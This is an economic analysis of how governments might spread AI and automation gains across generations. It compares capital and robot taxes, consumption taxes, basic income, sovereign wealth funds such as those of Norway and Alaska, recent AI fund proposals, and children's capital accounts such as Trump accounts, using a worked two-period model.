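The model's single tax after thirty years leaves savers with the same return as a yearly tax of about 21 percent on capital income. That rate is not unusual, but the government has to measure the income. If expected AI profits double the price of a retiree's shares, a tax on dividends misses the gain. A tax on gains at the time of sale lets the owner delay the tax by not selling, while a tax on each year's gains requires valuing untraded private companies every year. Growiec and colleagues point out that owners could also misstate what their capital is worth.

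Older voters have reason to object to the tax. The first retirees pay it without ever having received a grant. Later retirees received one when young, but repealing the tax would still give them 32 percent more to spend. The scheme lasts only if each cohort keeps paying for a benefit it has already received. If each generation is 20 percent smaller than the last, the model has five retirees for every four workers, so retirees could repeal the tax on their own.

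Real electorates also include many people in between. A 55-year-old may have substantial savings and only ten more years of wages to lose, so the tax could easily cost them more than a grant would bring. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than capital income. A grant that stays fixed while the economy grows would eventually become negligible, even if no one repealed it.

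### Taxing only robots

Gasteiger and Prettner study a tax that firms pay on robots but not on other machines, with the revenue going to people of working age. Firms replace some robots with other machines, which make workers more productive. Wages rise, people save more, and the economy ends up with more capital. If the tax is too high, lower returns outweigh these gains.

The best tax rate in their simulation is 55 percent, but their equations imply a welfare gain worth only about 0.02 percent of output, partly because robots make up less than half a percent of all capital in the simulated economy. The tax raises the level of income slightly but cannot start long-run growth. They also warn that it could slow innovation enough to make future generations poorer.

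The running example is a better test of the design because robots matter much more in it. Suppose the government takes half of what each robot produces, so that owners again receive 2 per robot. Savers keep their machines, and the wage stays at 0.272. The first retirees gain nothing, the next cohort gains 10 percent from its share of the revenue, and later cohorts eventually gain 25 percent. A tax on all capital income that also left the first retirees no better off would give every later cohort a gain of 39 percent. The robot tax does worse because it keeps savings in machines that produce less than robots would, so output initially rises by 6 percent instead of 19.

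Atolia and colleagues likewise find that workers would never vote to tax robots more heavily than other capital. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), however, finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start considering a switch to manual jobs.

A robot tax also makes more sense if the aim is to slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each ignores the effect of its layoffs on other firms' customers. A profit tax doesn't change that decision, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. A tax on each automated task makes automation less attractive. But the government then has to decide what counts as a robot, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research questioning whether such taxes are practical to define and administer. Software that sometimes assists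 an employee and sometimes does the job alone would be even harder to classify.

### Taxing consumption

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose relying mainly on consumption taxes as labor income shrinks. A constant consumption tax raises present and future prices by the same percentage, so it gives people no reason to save less. It has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 32 percent consumption tax, for example, is equivalent to taxing both at about 24 percent.

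The households in their model live forever, so it has no conflict between young and old. In the running example, the one-time tax on wealth falls on the people who are retired when the policy begins. If the government pays all the revenue to the young, a 32 percent consumption tax leaves the first retirees with the same 13 percent gain as the tax on capital income. The next cohort gains 12 percent, the one after it gains 19 percent, and the gain approaches 23 percent for cohorts far in the future. They do better than under the tax on capital income because saving earns the full return and the grants grow with the capital stock.

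But a consumption tax also takes money from retirees who own nothing and have gained nothing from robots. The government would have to compensate them, which would leave less for the young.

Korinek and Lockwood see two other uses for taxes on capital. First, income from land, scarce minerals or monopoly power is suitable for high taxes, because taxes don't reduce the amount of land or minerals that exists. But such income is hard to distinguish from an ordinary return on investment. Second, if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvested what they earned, a consumption tax would miss most of the economy. In a simple version of that case, the best yearly tax on their capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent.

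### A basic income

A universal basic income goes to everyone, including the retirees whose taxes would fund it. In the running example, giving each young person 0.080 would require giving each retiree the same amount. The tax rate would double to about 65 percent, even if people did not save less because they expected income in old age. Daruich and Fernández (2024) find in *Universal Basic Income* that a basic income helps older people but causes large losses for the young and for future generations. Much of the damage comes from its effects on children's skills and on what parents pass on.

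Benzell and colleagues get a more favorable result from the 17-region model in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* because they design the taxes so that no American generation or skill group loses. Without a policy, automation leaves low-skilled Americans born in 2020 almost 13 percent worse off. The basic income costs 5.1 percent of GDP in 2050, or about $650 a month per adult in 2017 dollars, and leaves young low-skilled workers about as well off as they would be without automation. High-skilled workers born in 2050 still gain 4.5 percent, compared with 24 percent without the policy.

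In this simulation, most of the money moves between workers, not from retirees to the young. Income tax rates rise by 10 to 14 percentage points for high-skilled workers and by 3.5 to 5 points for middle-skilled ones. Taxing capital instead would be close to impossible. Falling interest rates shrink the tax base and investors can leave, so the corporate tax rate would have to approach 100 percent. A consumption tax could work, but low-skilled workers would pay part of it, so the program would have to cost a further 1.5 to 2.5 percent of GDP.

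However, the simulated automation is mild. Labor's share of US income falls by only about 3 percentage points by 2050, and capital accumulates faster than it would without automation. If AI replaced much more labor income, capital would be a larger tax base and high-skilled workers might have far less to contribute.

### Borrowing to pay for the grants

The basic income in the 17-region simulation relies on borrowing for its first 20 years. With much less borrowing, workers close to retirement would pay the higher taxes and end up worse off. Public debt settles at 151 percent of GDP, compared with 106 percent without the program. With 30 years of borrowing, debt reaches 214 percent of GDP, and later workers pay 1 to 1.5 percentage points more in income tax. Moving the cost to later cohorts is defensible here because their middle- and high-skilled workers gain enough from automation to pay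 it.

Later cohorts in the running example have no such gains. The young are also the only people who can lend to the government, and money they put into bonds cannot buy machines or robots:

$$K_{t+1} = S_t - D_t$$

where $D_t$ is the amount of government debt they hold. Suppose the government borrows $100 for a grant instead of taxing retirees. The young save $30 of the grant but have to buy $100 of bonds, so capital falls by $70. At a return of 4, output in the next period is $280 lower.

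The government now owes $400. If it collects that sum from the people who received the grant, they repay it with full interest and gain nothing. If it pays only the interest and borrows the $100 again, taxpayers in every later generation owe $300 for that one grant. Wages would also fall, as with any drop in saving, if the bonds displaced equipment that people use. Borrowing the whole 0.080 for each young person would absorb nearly all of their savings.

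Debt is easier to sustain when the economy grows faster than the interest rate, because it then shrinks relative to income. In Benzell and colleagues' main scenario, the world interest rate is 3.2 percent in 2050, but it reaches 8.7 percent if automation shifts income to capital at ten times the historical pace. A government borrowing to fund the grants would therefore pay more interest when workers lose more to automation, which is also when the young would need the grants most.

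## Public investment funds

A government that supports the young by taxing capital income has to keep collecting that tax from every new cohort of retirees. It could instead take some of the capital once and hold it in a public investment fund, often called a sovereign wealth fund. The state keeps the principal and pays out the return, so one cohort's windfall can support every later cohort.

Sachs and Kotlikoff describe such a fund in their 2012 model. When machines suddenly improve, the government takes some of them from the retirees who own them. It earns the same return on them as any other owner, sets aside enough to replace them when they wear out, and pays the rest to the young. It does this in every later period but never repeats the levy. The levy applies only to machines, because the rest of retirees' wealth in the model consists of their own skills. In the example, the government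 takes 0.25 of 1.13 units of machines, or 22 percent. (The paper says 18 percent, which is the levy as a share of the stock of skills.)

### A one-time levy in the running example

In the running example, retirees own 0.082 units of capital when the return rises from 2 to 4. Suppose the government takes a share $x$ of it. Each unit in the fund then produces 4 units per period, of which the government reinvests 1 and pays out 3. With $K$ as retirees' capital before the levy, $T$ as the payment to each young person, and $w_L$ and $w_H$ as the wage before and after the improvement,

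$$T = 3xK, \qquad \text{retirees' welfare} \times \left[2(1-x)\right]^{0.3}, \qquad \text{later cohorts' welfare} \times \frac{w_H+T}{w_L}\,2^{0.3}$$

The table compares welfare with a world in which robots never improved.

| Share of capital taken | Payment to each young person | Capital in later periods | Cohort retiring as robots improve | Later cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.058 | +23% | −13% |
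| 12% | 0.029 | 0.076 | +18% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.061 | 0.097 | +13% | +15% |
| 50% | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0% | +42% |

Any levy between about 12 and 50 percent makes every cohort better off. Retirees can give up as much as half of their capital because what they keep earns twice as much. As with the tax, choosing a rate within that range is a question of fairness.

With a 25 percent levy, the payment replaces about three quarters of the fall in wages. Later cohorts also keep the full return of 4 on their own savings, because nobody taxes them in retirement. They therefore gain 15 percent, compared with 13 percent under the tax on capital income. However, the first retirees lose almost the same amount in both cases.

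The fund does better because it adds to national saving. Retirees would have spent the money that the government takes from them. If the government gives all of it to the young as a grant, they save 30 percent, which is just enough to keep capital at its old level of 0.082. The fund keeps a quarter of the money as principal and pays the rest to the young, who save 30 percent of what they receive, so 47.5 percent of the money becomes capital. The capital stock rises to 0.097 and output to 0.579, compared with 0.519 under the tax. Wages stay at 0.192 because the extra capital goes into robots, but the young now receive some of the income from robots.

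The fund also depends less on what people do with the payments. If the young spent everything they received, capital would still be 0.078 with the fund, but with grants it would fall to 0.058, the same as with no policy.

If savers own too few robots when the technology improves, the first retirees gain so little that a levy above about 14 percent would leave them worse off than if robots had never improved. The government should then wait to impose the levy until the next cohort, which gets the large windfall, retires.

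### How much to pay out

A fund that pays out its whole return stays the same size. In a growing economy, its payments would shrink relative to the economy, as a fixed grant would, but the government can avoid this by paying out less at first. Suppose the government takes 25 percent of retirees' capital and reinvests half of the fund's income each period instead of a quarter. The fund then doubles every generation. The next cohort gains 6 percent instead of 15, but the two after it gain 24 and 61 percent.

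The amount a fund can pay each person also depends on population size. If each generation is 20 percent smaller than the last, a fund of constant size can pay each young person 25 percent more than it paid each of their parents.

Governments will always be tempted to spend the fund's principal. If the government in the running example gave the entire fund to one young cohort, that cohort's gain would rise from 15 to 24 percent, and every cohort after it would lose 13 percent. Retirees have an equally strong reason to vote the money to themselves. With a fund, later governments don't need to renew a tax, but they control a large pool of money, and people not yet born cannot protect it.

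### Where the assets come from

A fund makes later cohorts richer only if somebody gives something up. If a company worth $100 billion gives a fund 5 percent of its shares, its other shareholders lose $5 billion, just as if they had paid a 5 percent tax on their holdings. The loss is the same whether the company issues new shares or its owners transfer existing ones.

Shares change hands, so the people who pay the levy may not be the ones who received the windfall. Once investors expect the government to take part of a company, the share price drops, and whoever owns the shares then bears the loss. A founder whose stake has grown a thousandfold loses the same percentage as a 30-year-old who bought last week.

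The government could instead borrow to buy shares at the market price. Nobody pays a levy, but the gain is much smaller, and in the running example it is zero. Selling bonds to the young takes savings away from private investment, but the government puts the same amount back by buying capital, so the capital stock doesn't change. The fund owes its lenders exactly what it earns.

Shares earn more on average than governments pay in interest, because shares are riskier. If the government borrows $100 at 4 percent and shares return 7 percent, the fund makes $3 a year after interest. If the shares then fall by 40 percent, the fund holds $60 of assets against $100 of debt, and future taxpayers owe the difference. Later cohorts earn the extra return by carrying that risk. They also don't recover any AI profits that were already reflected in the share price when the fund bought.

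A government with spare tax revenue can buy shares without borrowing, but then it matters who pays the tax. A fund financed by a wage tax would take money from the young and return it to them later. A fund is easiest to build from something the public already owns.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska built their funds with oil money. Oil can be sold only once, so spending the proceeds leaves less for later generations, while buying shares with them replaces the oil with another public asset that can last. In *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Liam Byrne (2026), a Labour member of the UK Parliament and chair of its Business and Trade Committee, argues that Britain wasted its own oil money and risks repeating the mistake with AI.

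Norway's Government Pension Fund Global receives the state's net income from oil and gas, which comes from high taxes on producers and the state's stakes in the fields. The government made the first deposit in 1996. By the end of 2025 the fund was worth more than 20 trillion kroner, or about $2 trillion, and investment returns accounted for more than half of that. Under a 2001 guideline, the government should on average spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. It first estimated that return at 4 percent and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017.

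The fund holds about $350,000 for each Norwegian, and 3 percent of that is more than $10,000 a year. The money goes into the general budget, so each cohort's benefit depends on what the government buys with it. Future Norwegians also have a claim on AI profits, because the fund owns shares in the largest American technology companies.

Evidence on how Norway's fund has affected different cohorts is limited because nobody can observe Norway without it. The fund has preserved oil wealth that earlier cohorts could have spent. But it has had to buy its assets at market prices, which rose in the years that Fagereng and colleagues studied.

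Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature may not spend. Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, writes in Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that the fund now holds $91 billion and helps pay for the state budget. A 2018 law limits yearly withdrawals to a fixed share of the fund's average value over five years, currently 5 percent. Five percent of the fund's present value is about $6,000 per resident, but each resident received a dividend of only $1,000 in 2025. Most of the rest pays for public services.

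Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, which later cohorts will inherit, but not the dividend paid to people alive today. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the legislature can set it annually like other spending.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend did not lower total employment, although it raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Lorenz Kueng found that recipients spent about a quarter of it on everyday goods and services within three months. These results come from payments of one or two thousand dollars a year. A payment large enough to replace most of a person's wage might affect work quite differently.

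Small differences in payout rates add up over a generation. If a fund earns 4 percent a year after inflation and pays out 3 percent of its value, it will be 30 percent larger after thirty years. If it pays out 5 percent, it will be 30 percent smaller. Alaska's fund therefore needs either higher returns than Norway's or new royalties to treat later cohorts as well as earlier ones.

### Proposals for AI funds

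The largest proposal in the United States is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public receives half of the AI business. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Roll Call (2026) reports. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* justifies public ownership by arguing that companies trained their models on billions of books, videos and conversations. By that argument, people in other countries contributed too, but the dividends would go to Americans.

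Present shareholders would pay for the fund, and a public commission would hold its shares. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and proposes an initial dividend of 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 per person. If labor's share of income fell by 5 percentage points in an economy of about $32 trillion, workers would lose $1.6 trillion a year, and the dividend would replace about a fifth of that.

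The dividend would also go to retirees. In the running example, splitting the fund's payments equally between young and old cuts the gain of later cohorts from 15 to about 4 percent. Americans not yet born would benefit if the fund lasted, but a 5 percent dividend would gradually use it up unless AI shares kept earning more than that after inflation. In June, the bill had no cosponsors, and Roll Call wrote that it was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

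The Trump administration has acquired shares in as many as thirty companies, in industries from steel to computer chips, according to the blogger Cameron (2026) in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. The best-known stake is in Intel. The government received about 10 percent of the company in 2025, largely in exchange for grants that Congress had already funded. Taxpayers paid for those shares, and Intel's other shareholders now own a smaller part of the company.

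President Trump has suggested extending the approach to AI. In June 2026 he spoke of making the public partners in AI companies and told reporters that "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one (Fortune 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into individual accounts for children. In an October interview, Trump still said only that he might do it (quoted in Cameron). About seven in ten Americans in a June survey wanted AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund (Schena), but the White House's $27 billion equity strategy has no rule for such a transfer. It also has no rule on saving the proceeds, so a later government could sell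 the shares and spend the money in a single year.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). The fund would buy a wide range of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI offered its ideas as a way to start a conversation and left open who would pay for the fund. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5 percent of the market value of large companies, payable in shares.

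Altman's tax starts small but would eventually take as much as Sanders's. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. The tax would also fall on future savers. If it applied to all capital in the running example, it would reduce the thirty-year return from 4 to about 1.9, slightly less than savers earned before robots improved. Later cohorts would then depend on the fund's payments for any gain. But a yearly tax has the advantage over a single levy that it also reaches companies that don't exist yet.

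In July, reports described a smaller plan. Moon (2026), citing the Financial Times, writes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent of their equity to a US fund. Cameron points to a later report that Altman had privately denied such a plan. At the valuations behind Sanders's $7 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth at most $700 billion. An annual 5 percent dividend on that amount would pay each American about $100.

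Anthropic has gone further toward setting up a fund, but the public would not own it. In October, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic mentions workers affected by AI as one example. It also plans to support research into AI's economic impact, according to The Business Journal's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

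Anthropic will own the fund through a limited liability company, so Anthropic's stockholders bear the cost only when the fund gives away shares or money. This structure makes it easy to change how the fund gives, which could help if AI affects workers in unexpected ways. It also gives nobody outside the company a right to payments, and in the announcement the company does not commit to preserving the fund's principal. Whether people born later benefit will depend on decisions the company has yet to make.

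*A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund for Britain. It would expand the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which invests £1 million to £10 million in each start-up it backs and provides time on public supercomputers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The new fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help a private company succeed. Electricity is one example of such help. In July, 315 more data-center projects were seeking connections to the British grid, and Byrne notes that companies such as Microsoft are being offered dates as late as 2033.

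Byrne's plan is closer to a sale than a tax. If an earlier grid connection is worth £50 million to a company, the state could ask for shares worth up to that amount and the company would have no reason to refuse. The public would own the shares, and a permanent fund could pay people not yet born. But the state can charge only for what it provides, so the fund would miss most of the profits that foreign AI companies make from British customers. The plan could also leave other electricity users waiting longer for connections.

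### Risk, control and regulation

Cameron argues that putting so much public money into a few AI companies is dangerous. If AI shares lost half their value, a dividend set at 5 percent of the fund's value would also fall by half. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have no purchase price or debt to recover, but people who relied on the dividend would still lose income. Using a five-year average, as Alaska does, would slow the fall to about 10 percent of the original payment each year.

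Concentration also has an advantage, because AI companies will probably be worth most if AI replaces a great deal of labor, which is when the young would most need the money. This protection would fail if competition made AI cheap. Workers could then lose pay while the gains went to companies that use AI, through higher profits, or to customers, through lower prices. New companies could also displace today's leaders, as in the model by Gârleanu and colleagues. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would be safer in both cases.

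Cameron also objects that technology companies pay small dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to pay out 5 percent a year and would lose influence as it sold them. If the fund started with half of each company and sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, it would own only about 11 percent after thirty years, though that stake could be worth more than the original one. The fund could therefore support later cohorts despite low dividends, but Sanders's plan also relies on the votes that come with the shares.

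Under the bill, a seven-member commission would use those votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday, Sanders said the public needs "a significant seat at the table" to prevent serious harm. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. Norway limits this problem by investing its oil fund only abroad and holding no more than 10 percent of the votes in any company. An American AI fund could not easily invest only abroad, but it could hold non-voting shares. It would still collect the financial return, which is all the fund in the running example needs.

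Ownership could also make the government a weaker regulator, a concern raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by $100 billion, a fund with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion, and one with a 50 percent stake would lose $50 billion. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

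The government already has an interest in AI companies' profits because it taxes them at 21 percent. A 5 percent stake would not change its incentives much, but a 50 percent stake would make it the largest owner of the industry it regulates. A levy on all companies would avoid much of this conflict of interest, because the fund would hold a small part of each company instead of half of a few for the same total value.

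## Capital accounts for children

A capital account gives each child some capital of their own, usually at birth, whereas with a public fund the state owns the capital and pays people an income from it. With accounts, the next cohort will earn profits as well as wages, so if machines later lower wages and raise the return on capital, the accounts make up for part of the loss. Thomas Paine proposed an early version in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), which would have given everyone £15 at the age of 21, paid for by a tax on inheritances.

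Money deposited at birth has a long time to grow. The table shows what $1,000 becomes, after inflation, at the two rates of return in the running example and at 5 percent a year.

| Yearly return | At age 18 | At age 25 | At age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (before robots improve) | $1,500 | $1,800 | $4,500 |
| 4.7% (after robots improve) | $2,300 | $3,200 | $20,200 |
| 5% | $2,400 | $3,400 | $23,800 |

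Even $23,800 is little compared with the wages a cohort could lose. Suppose a person would have earned $50,000 a year from age 25 to 65, and automation cuts that by 10 percent. At a 5 percent return, the deposit at birth that would replace the lost $5,000 a year is

$$D = \frac{5{,}000}{1.05^{25}} \times \frac{1-1.05^{-40}}{0.05} \approx \$25{,}300$$

A $1,000 deposit at birth would replace about $200 a year in lost wages. In the running example, wages fall by 29 percent, and replacing the full loss would take a deposit of about $74,000. About $27,000 would be enough to leave later cohorts no worse off, because their own savings also earn more.

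The United States has roughly 3.6 million births a year, so deposits of $27,000 would cost nearly $100 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of output. That is surprisingly affordable, but the $27,000 figure depends on the 5 percent return. At 2.3 percent, the deposit needed to replace a given wage would be almost three times as large. The accounts would also do nothing for people who are already 20, who may be the first to lose wages.

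### Each cohort needs its own deposit

A deposit for one cohort doesn't help the next one unless the recipients pass some of it on. In the running example, it doesn't help indirectly either, because extra capital goes into robots and leaves wages unchanged. If a program covers four years of births, a child born a year too late gets no deposit. To cover every cohort, the government has to find new money each time.

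How much the accounts help the young also depends on where the money comes from. Borrowed money would help them little, because they would later have to pay off the debt, as they would if a public fund borrowed. A tax on people who already own capital would transfer more to the young.

### Trump accounts

The largest program in operation is the United States' Trump accounts, which opened for deposits on July 4, 2026. They are retirement accounts with special rules for childhood. The IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025) explains that the government pays $1,000 to US citizens born from 2025 through 2028. Families and employers can add up to $5,000 a year. Nobody can normally take money out before the year the child turns 18. After that, most withdrawals before age 59½ carry an extra 10 percent tax, with exceptions for higher education and a first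 home.

By the end of July, the Treasury had processed sign-up forms for only about 5.6 million of the 73.4 million eligible children (Almazora, 2026, *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*). It then opened accounts for the rest, bringing the total to nearly 70 million (Tronco, 2026, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). The Treasury expects to open about two million more for each new birth year. Children born in 2029 will therefore still get an account, but under current law they won't get the $1,000.

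Even when a child is enrolled automatically, a parent still has to apply for the $1,000. About 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the money by early December, according to Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. At that rate, the payment averages about $250 per eligible child.

Private donors face a milder version of the problem, because charities can pay into unclaimed accounts and the money can grow before families claim it. The computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $250 to each of as many as 25 million children aged 10 and under. Dell says that over 90 percent of the accounts the couple helped fund remain unclaimed (CBS News' *Michael Dell says over 90% of Trump Accounts he helped fund*).

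*Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (White House, 2026) reports total deposits of more than $9 billion, which is about $130 per account. The program's website projects that $1,000 could grow to $243,000 by age 55. Tronco points out that this assumes shares return more than 10 percent every year for 55 years. American shares have historically earned about that much only before inflation. At a 5 percent annual return after inflation, the account would be worth about $14,600 in today's money.

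Elon Musk made the largest private pledge in October 2026, when he promised every American child a share in SpaceX, a rocket, satellite and AI company. One share was then worth about $146 (Crosby and Sims, 2026, *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts*). In November, SpaceX (2026) said it would give a new share to every "currently active" account and that Musk would match it. The two shares were then worth about $255 together (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*). SpaceX hasn't said whether unclaimed accounts qualify.

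Unlike the government's $1,000, this gift comes directly from people who own capital. If every account qualifies, SpaceX will create about 70 million shares, reducing existing shareholders' ownership by about 0.5 percent. Musk will match those shares from his personal holdings. He has also promised, on social media, another share every year. If that continued, a newborn would have about 18 shares by adulthood, worth $2,300 at the November price, and children born later would receive shares too. But children born in 2040 can't rely on that promise, and Lin notes that neither Musk nor SpaceX has explained how the yearly gift would work.

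### Connecticut, Britain and California

Connecticut's "baby bonds" program gives more money to fewer children. It invests $3,200 for each baby born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by the state's public health insurance for people with low incomes. The program covers about 15,000 babies a year, and their parents don't have to sign up. Between the ages of 18 and 30, recipients who live in the state and complete a course in personal finance can use the money for education, a home or business in Connecticut, or retirement saving. At a 5 percent return, the $3,200 would grow to about $7,700 by age 18 and $13,800 by age 30. The state set aside enough for roughly the first twelve years of births, and legislators will need to find more money for later ones.

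Britain's Child Trust Fund shows how a later government can end a program of capital accounts for children. The government gave £250 to most children born from September 2002, and £500 to those in poorer families. A new government cut the payments in 2010 and closed the program to children born after January 2, 2011. About six million children got an account, but their younger siblings often didn't.

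Many of the British accounts also lack an active owner. The tax authority opened accounts for more than a quarter of children because their parents had not done so. The money becomes available at 18, but by 2025 about 750,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, which held around £2,200 on average. Opening accounts automatically ensures that children have the money, but someone still has to trace the owners once they are adults.

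California is at a much earlier stage. In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order directing the state to explore "universal basic capital", along with worker ownership and standards for severance pay, according to a ZNetwork opinion article. The argument behind the order is that people need ownership more than charity. The order defers choices such as how large a stake to give and who should pay for it.

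### An experiment in Oklahoma

The best evidence on how accounts affect families comes from SEED for Oklahoma Kids, an experiment that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis began with the state of Oklahoma in 2007. They drew a random sample of newborns from birth records, and 2,704 mothers agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 1,358 of them to the program and 1,346 to a comparison group. Each child in the program automatically received $1,000 in the state's college savings plan. The mothers also got information about saving, and those with low or moderate incomes could have some of their deposits matched. Mothers in the comparison group could open an account in the same plan, but without these benefits.

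Automatic deposits reached almost every child in the program, since only one mother turned the account down. Few mothers in the comparison group opened one. The incentives to save had much less effect. After about four years, fewer than one in ten mothers in the program had deposited any of their own money.

The accounts also seem to have affected mothers. When the children were about four, mothers in the program had fewer symptoms of depression and were more likely to have kept or raised their hopes for their children's education. They also reported somewhat better social and emotional development in their children, especially in disadvantaged families. These effects are modest and rely on mothers' own reports. Only 37 percent of the sampled mothers took part, so the results may not hold for everyone.

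The children turned 18 in 2025, so it is too early to know how the accounts will affect their careers and wealth. The experiment also can't show how people would respond to $27,000 instead of $1,000. A large endowment might lead some people to work less. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish lottery winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1 percent of the prize. By that estimate, someone with $90,000 at age 25 would earn about $900 less a year.

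### Choosing who gets what, and when

With a fixed budget, giving every child the same grant leaves less for those who need it most. If Connecticut divided its spending on baby bonds among all newborns, each would get about $1,400 instead of the $3,200 that eligible newborns get now. Parents' income when a child is born is a poor guide to whether AI will replace that child's job decades later, but it is a better guide to whether the child will inherit little. Children with no inheritance have the least protection if wages fall. Equal grants are simpler, though, and may win more political support.

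Locking the money away until retirement may add less to saving than expected, because people can save less from their wages. People in the running example save 30 percent of their lifetime resources, so they would save $300 of a $1,000 cash grant. If the $1,000 is locked away instead, they can save $700 less from their wages and end up with the same total saving. In practice, most people don't make this adjustment. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2014 that about 85 percent of Danish savers did not respond to automatic pension contributions by saving less elsewhere, so their total saving rose.

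Withdrawal restrictions can also keep money from people when they need it most. A 22-year-old who can't find entry-level work might benefit more from paying for training or moving to another city than from a larger balance at 65. The American rules allow penalty-free withdrawals for college but not for ordinary living costs during unemployment. The British accounts have no restrictions after 18, which makes them more useful in an emergency but also makes it easy to spend the whole balance in a year.

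Trump accounts normally hold funds that track a broad index of American companies, and yearly fees can't exceed 0.1 percent. A notice in the Federal Register explains that the law excludes single-industry indexes, so parents can't choose a fund that holds only AI companies. But since September, charities and governments have been able to donate individual shares, which stay in the account for five years or until the childhood rules end, whichever comes first. With two SpaceX shares, the average account would have about two thirds of its money in one company. SpaceX's share price fell about 13 percent between Musk's first and second pledges (Berkowitz 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). The shares are a good gift but a risky way to insure a child against AI, because other companies could end up with the profits from it.

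Voluntary deposits widen the gaps between children. In an example from the investment company Fidelity, reported by News From The States, a family that adds $5,000 every year has nearly $200,000 when the child turns 18. An untouched $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 at the same 7 percent return. The White House's figure is $5,800, but it assumes a higher return. Most families will add far less than the maximum. *Trump Accounts draw more than $1 billion in family contributions* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that more than 3 million people had contributed just over $1 billion by late November, which is about $330 each.

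If AI replaces a parent's job, the employer's payments into the child's account also stop, when the family can least afford to replace them. Larger public deposits for children whose families add little would narrow the gap in account balances.

### Individual accounts or a common fund

Musk wants companies to give shares directly to people and urged Anthropic to do this with the shares in its new Public Benefit Fund. Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026) report in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* that Anthropic did not say whether it would. The Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *TIME op-ed* (2026) summarizes a broader argument by the council's founder, Lynn Forester de Rothschild, who wants to build ownership into the AI economy from the start instead of waiting for growth to reach everyone.

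Personal ownership has advantages over a fund. A later government can cut a dividend in its yearly budget, but taking money out of 70 million private accounts would be much harder. Owners can decide whether to use the money for education, a home or retirement income. The state also doesn't acquire a large block of votes in companies it regulates.

But an account belongs to one person, who can use it up. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them quickly for very little. Even an owner who waits until retirement may spend everything before dying, as people in the two-period model do. The next cohort then needs a new deposit, whereas a fund that keeps its principal can go on paying.

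An account can do the same if its owner has to give the original stake back. Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed something similar in *The Stakeholder Society* (1999). Each young American would receive $80,000, initially paid for by a tax on wealth, and would repay it with interest at death if they could. In the running example, suppose the government takes a quarter of retirees' capital as robots improve and gives it, with what it has just earned, to the young. Each receives a stake $E$ of 0.082. If they must pass on the same amount in old age, their lifetime resources are

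$$w_H + E - \frac{E}{4} = 0.192 + 0.061 = 0.254$$

Savings quadruple between youth and old age, so people can cover the payment in old age by saving a quarter of it when young. Every later cohort gains 15 percent, the same as with a public fund that starts with the same levy.

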